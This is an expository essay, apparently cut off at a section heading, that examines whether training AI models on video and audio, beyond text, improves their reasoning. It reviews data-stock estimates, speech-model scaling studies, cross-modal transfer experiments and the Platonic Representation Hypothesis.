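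In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), an interview for the journal *Dædalus*, LeCun recalled working on video prediction for at least ten years before text prediction took off, because he believed that "if we can do video, we can do everything". Video turned out to be much harder to predict than text. He now rejects the popular plan to "tokenize the world" and predict the next frames of a video as a language model predicts the next words. A network can give every token a probability because the vocabulary is finite, but nobody knows how to do this usefully for every possible frame. He wants the network to predict an abstract representation of what comes next and ignore the details that it can't predict.

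LeCun argues for P3, that sensory data holds knowledge that text lacks, and against P2, that prediction at scale works for any modality. The predictable fall in loss that Henighan and colleagues found for video doesn't settle his disagreement with P2, because he objects that networks trained to predict pixels form poor representations of what the images show. Anyone who cites the four-year-old as a reason to train a next-token predictor on YouTube is using his argument for P3 and leaving out his argument against P2.

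### The fear of running out of text

Developers also had a more practical reason to want video, since they might run out of text. In April 2024, Semafor's *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?* cited figures from Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, showing that the data on the internet was growing by about 7 percent a year while the data used to train AI was growing by 200 percent. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had estimated a 10 percent chance that a lack of data would halt scaling.

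Two months later Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated the usable stock of public human text at 300 trillion tokens (range 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion), after adjusting for quality and for training on the same text several times. They expected developers to run out sometime between 2026 and 2032. In 2022 they had forecast that good text would run out by 2024, but other researchers had since found that carefully filtered web pages can train a model better than curated collections such as books and papers, and that a few repetitions do little harm. In *AI in 2030*, published in September 2025, Epoch AI still thought that public text could run out before 2027.

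At three bytes a token, 300 trillion tokens would be 9 × 10¹⁴ bytes, nearly eight times what the four-year-old in LeCun's comparison has seen. The comparison would then favor text, but a model trained on all of that text would still have received no visual data.

Epoch AI made two estimates of the other stocks in 2024. One is in the revised version of the full paper, first posted as *Will we run out of data?* (2022), and the other in its report on scaling. All figures are in trillions of tokens:

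| Stock | *Will we run out of data?* | Epoch AI's scaling report |
|---|---|---|
| Text on the indexed web | 510 | about 500 |
| Images and video | 1,650 | about 400 |
| Sound | no estimate | 50 to 100 |

The two estimates agree on text but differ fourfold on visual data, mainly because of video. The paper's total implies about 45 trillion seconds of video at 30 tokens per second, while the report assumes 10 trillion seconds at 22. At Gemini's rate of 258 tokens per second, even the smaller amount of video would come to 2,580 trillion tokens, five times the text on the indexed web. Audio adds little under any of these assumptions. After allowing for quality, repetition and future growth, Epoch AI estimated that there are 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion usable tokens across all modalities. The wide range mainly reflects how little is known about how many tokens images, video and audio are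 worth.

For a company that is short of text, the attraction of video is easy to see. Epoch AI estimated that pictures and video would allow training runs ten times larger than text alone. But this is a different argument from P3. It treats video as a substitute for text, and a substitute is only useful if training on it improves the abilities that the company wanted more text for. That is P4, the premise about transfer. Epoch AI noted that research on transfer between modalities was scarce and declined to conclude that it would help. (Transcripts of recordings avoid the problem, since they really are more text.)

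*AI in 2030* predicted that developers would get around the shortage of text with synthetic data, which models generate themselves, as well as with other modalities such as video. Synthetic data works best where a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming, and models have since advanced the most in those fields. So the shortage of text is a weaker reason to want video now than it seemed in 2024.

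### How much of a video is worth predicting

Networks have learned less from video than people hoped. Sergey Levine, a roboticist at UC Berkeley and co-founder of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, pointed out in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*) that the idea of getting intelligence from predicting video is older than the idea of getting it from text, yet text produced useful systems first.

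He asked Patel to imagine a camera pointing out of the building at a street with clouds, water, cars and pedestrians. A network that has to predict what happens next could learn how people behave in crowds or how ice particles behave in the clouds. Someone could spend decades on the clouds and never get to the pedestrians. All of this is real knowledge, and the supply is endless. Text is different because people have already chosen what to include. A written account of the same street would mention the man who ran for the bus and leave out the ice particles.

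LeCun makes nearly the same point with his favorite illustration. In The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* (July 2026), he says that anyone who drops a bottle knows it will fall and perhaps splash, but can't predict every droplet. LeCun thinks a better training objective would let a network ignore the droplets. Levine expects a robot's purpose to focus its attention, because only some things matter to its job.

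Levine similarly thinks his own company's recordings of robots at work, though enormous in bytes, have comparatively low information density because each moment is so much like the last. He preferred to compare them with the datasets used for multimodal training rather than with raw bytes on the internet.

If Levine is right, the fact that a child has taken in 10¹⁴ bytes of vision doesn't show that the child has learned more than 10¹⁴ bytes of text could teach. Text may still leave out things worth knowing. A street is full of things that nobody writes down, and some of them matter to a machine that has to cross it. The objection is that video may contain this knowledge, but a network trained to predict everything in the video will use most of its computation on the rest.

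When Fridman suggested that language might already hold enough wisdom to build a model of the physical world, LeCun replied that people do much of their thinking without words, and asked him to imagine rotating a water bottle 90 degrees. Nobody needs language for that, and few people would bother to describe the result. This is a better argument for P3 than the byte count because writers have little reason to record this kind of knowledge.

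However, text has turned out to contain more of this knowledge than expected. Levine told Patel that current language models and vision-language models make reasonable guesses about everyday situations, such as what will happen to someone who walks past a slippery-floor sign. Five years earlier, he said, researchers had almost no idea how to give a machine that kind of common sense. His company starts from such a model when it trains its robots, then has to add what the model lacks, including the fine control needed to fold a shirt. P3 therefore seems to hold better for movement, exact shapes and timing than for general facts about what falls, breaks or spills, which people mention often enough for models to learn from text.

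Levine had offered a further explanation in June 2025, in *Language Models in Plato's Cave*, an essay in his newsletter, *Learning and Control*. He argues that a text model doesn't learn about the world as a child does. It learns from what people wrote after they had seen the world and thought about it, and so copies the results of human thought. This would explain why next-token prediction produces abilities like those of the human mind from text but hasn't done so from video, which is much closer to what a child gets. The failure on video also counts against the idea that the mind learns in a similar way, which might otherwise appeal to scientists because they tend to trust a simple theory that explains a lot. The title refers to Plato's prisoners, who see only shadows on a wall, which in the essay stand for the traces that human thinking leaves on the internet.

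This explains why models learned so efficiently from text, and it doesn't require text to contain more information than video. It also implies that a model can't get from text what no one has put into it, at least not by copying. Reasoning can take a model further, as the mathematical proofs of 2026 show, but a model that has only read about ropes may have to see a particular wet rope pulled, or pull it, to find out how it behaves.

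### Ten bits a second

Two neuroscientists at Caltech, Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, looked at the other end of the process. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025) they estimated how much information people express in what they do. A fast typist manages about 120 words a minute, or ten letters a second, and English carries only about one bit per letter because each letter is fairly predictable from those before it. That makes 10 bits a second. Other demanding activities gave similar rates, while the senses take in about a billion bits a second. (Their figure for the senses is much higher than LeCun's because they counted at the receptors, before the retina compresses the signal for the optic nerve.)

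At 10 bits a second, a child's 16,000 waking hours amount to 72 megabytes, less than a millionth of LeCun's total. At five letters a word and one bit a letter, 20 trillion words of text come to 12.5 million megabytes. By this standard, the language model has had far more experience than the child, yet the child learns more efficiently.

Zheng and Meister's result makes it hard to treat every byte that enters the eye as something learned. But it measures how fast people can choose what to do, not how much they retain or how much input they need. Recognizing a friend in a crowd yields only a few bits, but the brain may have needed years of rich visual input to become able to do it. Their estimate is compatible with most of the billion bits a second being wasted, and also with the brain using them to work out which ten matter.

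### People who have never seen

A comment on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that comparisons of a model's training data with a person's sensory data should include blind and deafblind people. It also argues for counting the images that current models train on, which LeCun's calculation leaves out. Someone blind from birth has received none of the 10¹⁴ bytes of visual data in that calculation. Blind people still learn to speak, reason, do mathematics and find their way around, so general intelligence can't depend on receiving that much visual data.

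Even people born blind know a good deal about how things look. *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) compared how 20 people blind from birth and a group of sighted people sorted and ranked animals by size, height, shape, skin texture and color. The two groups largely agreed on everything except color. If the blind participants had simply remembered descriptions, they should have done best on color, because sighted people find it the easiest of these features to put into words. They seem instead to have inferred an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is, which can tell them a bat's texture but not a flamingo's color.

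For P3, this means that sight and language overlap a great deal, and that reasoning can fill in part of what language omits. But blind people learn from handling objects, bumping into furniture, hearing things fall and noticing what their own movements do, not only from text. Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing at 19 months, learned language through touch. Human babies also start with brains that evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years, whereas a network starts from random weights, so what is enough for a blind child may not be enough for a network.

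The evidence from blindness refutes LeCun's argument from byte counts but is consistent with his broader position. He told Fridman that intelligence needs grounding in some reality, which could be simulated rather than physical. A blind child would get that grounding from touch and their own movement, which a video doesn't provide.

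## What adding audio achieved

Developers added audio to language models before they added video, so audio is the first test of the argument. They have used recordings to get more text, to let people talk with a model, and to teach a model language without any text.

Transcription is the simplest of these uses, though a model that trains on transcripts is still learning from text. The New York Times reported in April 2024 that OpenAI had transcribed more than a million hours of YouTube videos with Whisper, its speech recognizer, and had trained GPT-4 on the transcripts. At 12,000 tokens an hour, a million hours of nonstop talk makes 12 billion tokens, about 1/2,500 of the 30 trillion that LeCun assumes for a typical model. Transcripts may be more useful than the same amount of written text, since people say things that they rarely write down.

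OpenAI made conversation a selling point in May 2024 when it introduced GPT-4o, which could take in speech and answer in speech without a separate transcription step. Such models can react to a tone of voice and reply quickly. They usually get their knowledge from text, so their success is weak evidence that a network can learn much from sound. Learning language from recordings alone is a much harder test of P2, the premise that prediction at scale works for any modality.

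### Learning language from speech alone

Children learn to talk before they can read, which inspired researchers to train networks on speech alone. In *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models*, Cuervo and Marxer (2024) measured how quickly such models improve. They trained more than 50 of them, with 20 million to 823 million parameters, on 160,000 hours of spoken English. Nearly half of it was short children's stories read aloud by a speech synthesizer, and much of the rest was audiobooks. Each second of speech became 25 tokens. They compared the models with Pythia, a family of text models with up to 6.9 billion parameters.

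The loss on speech followed the same kind of curve as the loss on text:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. For speech, α was 0.25 and β was 0.24, while an earlier study found 0.35 for both in text. A speech model therefore needs 16 times as many parameters to halve the part of the loss that depends on model size, while a text model needs about 7 times as many.

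Cuervo and Marxer also tested what the models had learned about language. In each test a model compares two versions of something and passes if it gives the right one a higher probability, so guessing scores 50 percent. BLIMP pairs a grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one. Story Cloze offers a sensible and a wrong ending to a four-sentence story. Topic Cloze is easier, because the wrong ending comes from some other story. Scores rose in proportion to C^γ, where C is the computing used in training, but γ was smaller for speech:

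| Test | γ, text | γ, speech | Extra computing for speech to match a tenfold increase for text |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIMP (grammar) | 0.066 | 0.021 | 1,400 times |
| Story Cloze | 0.046 | 0.017 | 500 times |
| Topic Cloze | 0.039 | 0.025 | 36 times |

Cuervo and Marxer concluded that speech models improve "up to three orders of magnitude more slowly" than text models, though the factor depends on how much computing is added. If a text developer used a hundred times as much computing as before, a speech developer would need to use nearly two million times as much as before to get the same relative gain in grammar.

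That last number is only a rough estimate, since it comes from extending the curves far beyond the experiments. Cuervo and Marxer thought their extrapolations were too optimistic, because scores level off as they approach their maximum. But they also used the same training settings at every scale, which tends to waste computing power in large runs and may have made speech look worse than it is. The speech and text models were also trained on different data.

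One of their side experiments shows that a falling loss can be misleading. They merged common sequences of speech tokens into single tokens, which shortened the data by about 40 percent. The loss then fell faster as computing power increased, but the test scores rose more slowly, and Story Cloze scores didn't seem to improve at all.

Apple has since tried a much larger model and a different method. In *Scaling Properties of Continuous Diffusion Spoken Language Models*, Ramapuram, Dhekane and colleagues (2026) generated speech by diffusion instead of token by token, and again found that the loss fell predictably. Most measures of sound quality came close to those of real recordings with little computing, but the coherence of the content did not. Their largest model, which had 16 billion parameters and trained on tens of millions of hours of conversation, could produce emotional conversations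 among several speakers in several languages, but still couldn't stay coherent for long. It even had some indirect help from text, because it used part of Whisper, which OpenAI had trained on recordings with transcripts.

Ramapuram and colleagues estimated that speech-only models in general have the language skills of a three- or four-year-old. Apple's model was trained on at least 600 times as many hours of audio as a four-year-old has spent awake. The researchers concluded that further scaling was impractical without a better way to represent speech, a new kind of model, or text.

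### Why speech is harder to learn from than text

Speech takes far more tokens than its transcript, and the same word sounds different each time someone says it. Speech datasets also cover fewer subjects than the web does. *Why Do Speech Language Models Fail to Generate Semantically Coherent Outputs?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tried to separate some of these causes by converting the same 50,000 hours of audiobooks into several forms and training a model with 1.1 billion parameters from scratch on each. Because the content was the same, differences in subject matter can't explain the results.

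The experiment started with letters and first replaced them with phones, the individual sounds of speech. It then repeated each phone for as long as it lasted in the recording, which made the sequence five times as long without adding any words. Finally, it used real speech tokens at the same rate. The word test measures how well a model can tell real words from invented ones. Perplexity measures how poorly another language model predicts the text that a model produces, so lower is better.

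| Form of the audiobooks | Tokens per second | Words | Grammar | Topic Cloze | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | 14.5 | 85.6% | 73.3% | 66.0% | 55 |
| Phones | 10 | 85.8% | 74.5% | 66.6% | 69 |
| Phones repeated for their duration | 50 | 85.5% | 66.2% | 58.3% | 130 |
| Speech tokens | 50 | 50.8% | 57.3% | 52.9% | 313 |

Spelling words by sound did little harm. Longer sequences lowered scores for grammar and for staying on topic by about eight points each, but the model could still recognize words. With real speech tokens, word recognition fell to the level of guessing. Wang and colleagues attribute this to variation in rhythm, accent and tone, which gives each word a huge number of possible token sequences. That probably explains most of the drop, but the switch to speech tokens also introduced the tokenizer's mistakes. The phones were clean labels because they came from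 matching recordings to their transcripts.

Much of what a recording adds to a transcript is variation in how people sound, which also makes words hard to learn. A network that has to predict every token of speech uses much of its capacity to model that variation. Levine's objection to predicting everything in a video applies here too.

### Starting from a text model

Most developers no longer try to train speech models without text. Maimon, Hassid and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Analysis of Interleaved Speech-Text Language Models*, continued training finished text models on sequences that switch between text and speech. A sentence might begin as text, continue as speech tokens and end as text again, so the model has to use what it learned from one to predict the other. They first transcribed the recordings with Whisper to find where each word began and ended.

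This worked far better than speech alone. Their largest model scored 66.7 percent on the spoken Story Cloze test, against 56.7 percent for Cuervo and Marxer's best, although it trained on fewer tokens. A gap between speech and text remained. On a harder version with several voices, the model scored 60.3 percent, while the text model it came from scored 75.1 percent on the same stories in writing. Guessing would score 50 percent, so the model's margin over chance on speech was about two-fifths of the text model's margin on writing. On the easier topic test, it was four-fifths.

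The best way to spend computing changed as well. For one budget, the speech-only curves recommended a model with 463 million parameters and 72 billion tokens of training. Maimon and colleagues did best with 7 billion parameters and only 4.2 billion tokens. In other words, it paid to start from a larger text model and give it less speech. (Their budgets leave out the computing that went into the text models in the first place.)

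In September 2026, Chou, Zhou and Livescu published a cleaner comparison, *Quantifying the Generation Modality Gap in Speech-Text Language Models*. They trained three versions of one small text model further on 10,000 hours of recordings, one on the speech, one on the transcripts and one on both. The combined version writes an internal text slightly ahead of the speech it produces. Each version then continued short prompts, and another language model scored the words by perplexity, where lower is better. On one dataset the perplexity was 186.5 for speech only, 53.0 for the combined version and 30.2 for text only. On a logarithmic scale, which the training loss also uses, adding text closed about 70 percent of the gap between speech only and text only.

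Adding more speech helped much less, with four and a half times as many hours lowering the speech-only model's perplexity only from 182 to 149. The small combined model did about as well as a published speech model with 16 times as many parameters and 24 times as much training speech, but it matched the speaker's voice less closely and sounded slightly worse. During training, its internal text became coherent before its speech did, which suggests that the model uses the text to plan its speech.

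### Answering spoken questions

Understanding speech is easier than generating it, and the gap between speech and text has narrowed more in understanding. In *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs*, Cuervo, Seto and colleagues (2025) gave models spoken versions of six tests of knowledge, language and reasoning, and compared each model with the original text model reading the same questions. Three models scored 18 to 26 points lower than their text counterparts. Qwen2.5-Omni scored only 5 points lower, which roughly fits the claim in the *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* that it follows spoken instructions about as well as written ones. But transcribing the questions with Whisper and passing them to a text model lowered scores even less, by 2 to 3 points.

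Cuervo and colleagues traced the loss to two problems. A model can forget some of what it knew as a text model, and it can respond differently to the same sentence in speech and in writing. This mismatch explained most of the variation in spoken scores. With ordinary next-token training on audiobooks and conversations, the mismatch grew as the amount of data increased, so more data of the same kind doesn't close the gap. Training the model to copy the probabilities that the original text model gave for the same words in writing reduced the mismatch. Adding a little synthetic speech on missing subjects, mostly technical ones, helped further, so narrow training data is also a cause of the gap. The resulting model with 3 billion parameters lost 4.6 points, after training on less than a tenth as much speech as Qwen2.5-Omni.

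Much larger gaps appeared when people tested live voice assistants on hard problems. Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability*, built a test called VERA from 2,931 existing questions: competition mathematics, graduate-level science, web research, factual recall, and finding details in long documents. They rewrote the questions so that they made sense aloud and had a speech synthesizer read them. These are some of the scores, in percent:

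| System | Mathematics | Science | Factual recall | Average of all five | Seconds until it responds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-realtime, by voice | 6.1 | 13.0 | 27.4 | 11.3 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4o, by text | 10.4 | 21.7 | 37.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 |
| LiveAnswer, by voice | 59.1 | 31.7 | 31.0 | 27.0 | 10.5 |
| GPT-5 at low effort, by text | 74.8 | 42.2 | 48.3 | 51.7 | 4.5 |

Lin and colleagues emphasize that GPT-realtime, OpenAI's voice model, scored 68.7 points lower than GPT-5 in mathematics. But GPT-5 reasons at length before it answers. GPT-4o, which doesn't, scored only 10.4 percent when tested in text, so nearly all of the gap is between two models working in text. Voice itself may account for only a few points, and even that is uncertain, because GPT-4o and GPT-realtime are different models and only GPT-4o could search the web.

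LiveAnswer, which Lin and colleagues built themselves, supports this reading. It transcribes the question, passes the text to GPT-5, and uses a second model to turn GPT-5's reasoning into speech. In mathematics, it recovered most of GPT-5's score and lost the rest in the retelling. The retelling did more damage on the long-document test, where the answer has to match the source exactly. LiveAnswer scored 0.2 percent on that test, compared with 80.8 percent for GPT-5.

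Lin and colleagues nevertheless argue that too little time to think isn't the main cause. They point to Audio Flamingo 3, an open model whose thinking mode took 15 seconds instead of 2.4 and did no better. But it solved none of the mathematics problems in either mode, so the result doesn't show whether a stronger model would benefit from more time. They also offer a more plausible explanation, that a model can't take back a mistake once it has started to speak, while a model that reasons in text can revise before it answers. All these systems date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to how well the voice models of late 2026 reason.

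### What sound adds

A transcript leaves out tone of voice, music, hesitation, who is speaking, and sounds such as a failing engine or a glass breaking in the next room. A model needs audio to pick these up. But Ghosh and colleagues note that most models that take in video still don't process the soundtrack together with the picture, and they cite evidence that in those that do, the deeper layers favor visual information and suppress audio.

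Hearing more is a new ability, but P4 requires that learning from sound also improve performance elsewhere. None of these studies shows that it does. The clear improvements so far have come from text training helping models with speech. Cuervo and colleagues also tested speech-trained models on written questions, and the four existing models averaged 2 to 14 points below the text models they came from. Their own two models gained only 0.5 and 0.9 points, and the training was designed to keep them close to the original text model, not to teach them anything new about the world. Maimon and colleagues' largest model fell from 75.1 to 72.5 percent on written stories.

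## Whether learning from images and video improves reasoning in general

Learning from sound has not yet made a model better at tasks that don't involve sound, but images and video show far more of the world than recordings of speech do. If P4 is right, training a model on images and video should also improve its performance on written problems that don't involve vision.

To test this, a developer can train two networks of the same design on the same text, add images or video to the training of one, and give both the same written problems. The problems must not contain pictures, or the network trained on visual data could score higher just by seeing them. If that network does better, there is positive transfer. If the two do equally well, there is no transfer. If the network with visual data does worse, the modalities compete for its limited capacity.

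The result also depends on what the developer keeps equal. If both networks get the same amount of text, the one that also gets images uses more computing, and the comparison shows whether images teach anything that carries over to text. If both use the same amount of computing, the one that gets images gets less text, and the comparison shows whether images help more than additional text would. P4 requires only that images teach something that carries over to text. Neither comparison is common. *Acquiring Linguistic Knowledge from Multimodal Input* (2024) noted that few teams that train new multimodal models test them on language alone.

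### Early signs of transfer and competition

In March 2023, OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 gave exam scores for the model with and without vision. On the quantitative part of the GRE, a test for admission to graduate school, the version with vision scored 163 out of 170 and the version without it scored 157. Both scored 298 out of 400 on the bar exam. The version with vision did better in one American school mathematics contest (60 points to 48, out of 150) and worse in another (30 to 36). These scores are weak evidence that learning from images improves reasoning in general, because some of the exams include diagrams, which only one version could see, and OpenAI didn't disclose how the training of the two versions differed.

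The same month, Google presented PaLM-E, a language model with an attached image encoder, trained on robot planning and on questions about pictures. Google reported positive transfer, meaning that training on everything together produced better robot plans than training on the robot tasks alone. But while robot planning improved, language generation got worse. The smallest version lost about 87 percent of its original performance on language generation tests, while the largest, with 562 billion parameters, lost only about 4 percent.

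Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, found a formula for this effect of size. They ran more than 250 experiments with text, images, captioned images, speech, transcribed speech, computer code and molecules written as strings of symbols. For a model that trains on two of these in equal parts, they fitted the loss as

L₁₂ = (L₁ + L₂) / 2 − C + A / N^α + B / D^β

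L₁ and L₂ are the losses of two separate models that each train on one kind of data, and N and D again stand for parameters and training tokens. C is the most that combining the two kinds of data can reduce the loss. The last two terms are the increase in loss from competition between them, which shrinks as the model and the dataset grow. Once C exceeds their sum, the combined model does better than the separate ones. For speech and text, the formula predicted that this would happen at about 28 billion parameters and 45 billion tokens. Aghajanyan and colleagues then trained a combined model with 30 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, and it did better than the separate models.

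The formula averages the losses on both kinds of data, so it doesn't show which loss improved. In later work on speech and text, most of the benefit went to speech. Aghajanyan and colleagues also didn't include video.

### Training on text and video from scratch

Most multimodal models are built on a text model that has already been trained, which makes it hard to tell what they learned from pictures and what they learned from text. In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training their models from scratch. The team came from Meta and New York University. LeCun was one of its senior advisers and took part before he left Meta, according to The Decoder's *LLM text data is drying up, but Meta points to unlabeled video*.

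Their network learns to predict the next token of text and, for pictures and video, to remove noise from the next frame. A ready-made encoder, SigLIP 2, turns each frame into 256 lists of numbers, and the network learns to reconstruct these lists rather than pixels. Text and frames share attention layers, in which tokens exchange information, but have separate feed-forward layers, which process one token at a time. SigLIP 2 had already learned from captioned pictures, so only the main network started from scratch. That earlier training probably had little effect on the text results, which were about the same with other encoders and with raw pixels.

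Every model in the comparison trained on 520 billion tokens of text, and all but one also trained on 520 billion tokens of visual data. The model whose visual data was all video trained on about 560,000 hours of it, at one frame a second. That is 35 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake.

Tong and colleagues measured text ability by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts unseen text better. Compared with the text-only model, the model trained with video predicted web text slightly better, but all the multimodal models did slightly worse on a collection of notes that differed more from the training text. Captioned pictures harmed text prediction more than video did, which Tong and colleagues attribute to the captions being unlike ordinary web text. Text prediction got worse when they replaced the captions with machine-written ones, which are even less like web text.

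So video and text hardly compete within one model. But P4 requires a benefit, and training on video left the model's ability to predict text almost unchanged. The experiment could have missed some transfer. Video never trains the feed-forward layers for text, so whatever the network learns from video can reach text only through attention. Perplexity is also an average over all words, few of which depend on knowing how things look or move. Tong and colleagues also didn't test written reasoning.

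They did find transfer to visual tasks. With a fixed amount of image data, adding text improved the generated images, while adding images hardly affected text. A model trained on 20 billion tokens of questions about pictures and 80 billion tokens of plain video answered such questions better than one trained on 100 billion tokens of the questions alone. Replacing the video with plain text also worked, so the benefit wasn't specific to video.

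Video helped most when the model had to predict what a robot's camera would see after a given movement. Adding 50 billion tokens of general video to 50 billion tokens of navigation recordings improved the model's route planning more than adding another 50 billion tokens of recordings did. In another experiment, the model already performed competitively when navigation recordings made up only 1 percent of its training data. However, the plans covered only two seconds, and every version of the model had some recorded actions to learn from.

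### How much data vision needs

Tong and colleagues also measured how best to divide a computing budget C between a larger model and more data. They fitted the best model size as C^a and the best amount of data as C^b, where a and b add up to 1. They did this for ordinary networks and for mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of their many small subnetworks, called experts.

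| Network and data | a | b | Model size for 10 times the computing | Data for 10 times the computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, text | 0.47 | 0.53 | 3.0 times | 3.4 times |
| Ordinary, vision | 0.37 | 0.63 | 2.3 times | 4.3 times |
| Mixture of experts, text | 0.41 | 0.59 | 2.6 times | 3.9 times |
| Mixture of experts, vision | 0.36 | 0.64 | 2.3 times | 4.4 times |

These small differences have a large effect as models grow. The best amount of data grows with model size N as N^(b/a), so in an ordinary network the ratio of visual data to text needed grows as N^(0.63/0.37 − 0.53/0.47), or about N^0.57. Going from 1 billion to 1 trillion parameters multiplies that ratio by 51. No single training plan then suits both modalities, because a developer has to give the model either too little visual data or far more text than it needs. With a mixture of experts, the same calculation gives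 a factor of about 10, counting only the parameters used for each token.

These are long extrapolations, because the comparisons only went up to about 10²¹ operations, roughly 1/300 of the number used to train GPT-3. If the trend holds, prediction at scale works for vision, as P2 claims, but vision takes up a growing share of the budget.

### Tests of written reasoning

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, tested P4 more directly. They trained models of six sizes from scratch on 250 billion tokens of text, with or without up to 75 billion tokens of captioned images and illustrated documents, and gave them 16 written tests. These are some of the scores of the largest models, which use 3 billion parameters for each token, in percent:

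| Written test | Text only | With 75 billion multimodal tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Hard questions from many subjects (MMLU-Pro) | 24.9 | 27.7 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 48.8 | 52.4 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 26.7 | 26.3 |
| Mixed reasoning puzzles (BBH) | 45.0 | 40.8 |
| Mazes and maps described in words (SpatialEval) | 36.0 | 41.4 |
| Everyday physical know-how (PIQA) | 78.4 | 77.8 |
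| Average of all 16 | 44.8 | 46.0 |

Wu and colleagues treat the averages as roughly equal, which seems right because individual scores vary considerably from one version to the next. They consider spatial reasoning the clearest case of transfer and say that the gain grows with model size, but their full results don't show a steady increase. The gain was 9 points for the model with 590 million active parameters, 0.4 points for the next larger one and 5.5 points for the largest. Still, the models trained with images were ahead at every size except the smallest.

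The result on physical know-how is more surprising. According to P3, pictures contain knowledge about objects that text lacks, and this test should be a good way to detect it, but the score didn't rise. The test may mostly cover things that people also write about, and still images don't show how anything moves.

The models trained with images also used more computing. Wu and colleagues estimated that with this share of images, a developer needs about 17 percent more computing to reach the same loss on text. The figure would have been 30 percent if the images had contributed nothing, so they helped the model learn text, though part of that help may have come from the words that accompanied them. A developer who only wants a better text model would still do better to spend the money on text.

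Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, looked for transfer inside trained models. They averaged a model's internal states separately for text and for images, then scaled the difference between the two averages to length 1 to get a direction v. While the model worked on a text-only problem, they removed the part of each internal state h along v, replacing h with h − (h·v)v. This should do little harm if the model doesn't use anything visual for such problems.

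Removing this direction from Chameleon, a natively multimodal model with 7 billion parameters, lowered its accuracy at following written directions by 27.6 points and raised its accuracy on true-or-false logic by 5.6. Removing the same direction from LLaMA, a comparable text-only model, lowered accuracy on the first task by only about 2 points. Zhang and colleagues found similar effects in other multimodal models and on written problems about mental rotation and paper folding. In Alibaba's Qwen3-VL with 8 billion parameters, however, the removal hardly affected following directions and instead lowered accuracy on questions about colored objects. The text models behind the Qwen3-VL family also showed part of the effect before any visual training.

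This shows that models use the changes that visual training made to them, but it doesn't show that they reason better than they would have without it. Together with the test scores, it supports a narrow version of P4, that learning from images helps somewhat with written problems about space. None of these experiments shows a general improvement in reasoning.

Evidence that training on text improves reasoning in other modalities is easier to find. *Text-Centric Post-Training for Omni-Modal Reasoning* (2026) reports that extra training on written reasoning alone raised all nine of Qwen2.5-Omni's scores for reasoning across modalities, although the model's perception got worse.

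### Whether text and images lead to the same representations

One possible reason for the weak transfer is that text already teaches a network much of what pictures would. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that as models improve, their internal representations become more alike, even when one has learned from text and another from images. It proposes that the models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains the hypothesis by describing images, texts and sounds as partial observations of the same underlying world.

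The two models can't be compared number by number because each arranges its representations in its own way, so Huh and colleagues compared which things each model treats as similar. They gave a vision model a set of pictures and a language model the captions. For each picture, they listed the other pictures that the vision model placed closest to it, did the same for its caption in the language model, and counted how many items appeared on both lists. Larger and better language models had more overlap with vision models. But the highest overlap was about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it is unclear whether that is a lot.

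Critics doubt both the measurement and its interpretation. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that the link between a model's performance and its similarity to other models appears only with this nearest-neighbor measure. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), Gröger and colleagues argue in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) that some of the apparent agreement may come from chance correlations, which can arise more easily in larger models.

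*The Concept of Representation in ML* adds a philosophical objection, the disjunction problem. Suppose a network enters the same internal state for pictures of horses and for pictures of cows in poor light. The state could stand for "horse", with occasional mistakes, or for "horse or badly lit cow", and correlations alone don't determine which. So two models can group things the same way without representing the same reality.

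If the hypothesis is true, video would mostly repeat what a model can learn from text, though the model might learn it sooner with video. However, a test with captioned pictures can only detect agreement about what captions and pictures have in common. A vision model could know exactly how a cup tips over, which no caption mentions, and the test wouldn't show it. Convergence on what captions and pictures share is therefore compatible with P3.

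Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws*, offer a way to separate new information from repetition. They divide what two modalities reveal about an answer into four parts:

I = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

R is redundant information, which either modality supplies. U₁ is information that only the first modality supplies, U₂ is information that only the second supplies, and S is synergy, which appears only when a network has both. In one experiment, a network received an image of four digits and a recording of four digits, with the same third digit in both. One part of the answer was the last digit of the sum of the image's fourth digit and the recording's fourth digit, to which neither modality alone gives any clue.

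Ma and Narayanan kept the total data fixed and varied how much of it came in matching pairs of images and recordings. Unpaired images and recordings helped the network learn the redundant and unique parts, as long as it also had some pairs. It learned the synergy only from pairs, and only once it had enough of them, at least about 2,900 in the digit experiment. The networks were small and chose from fixed lists of answers, so the threshold itself won't apply to large models.

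If the principle does carry over, silent video without text can teach a model what sight alone shows, but not what depends on matching sight with language. This fits the results of Tong and colleagues, who found that captioned pictures were essential for learning to answer questions about images. It also means that the kind of video matters, not just the amount. A film with narration that describes the action would be more useful for learning to match sight with language than the same film without sound.

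### Spiegel's objection to joining modalities

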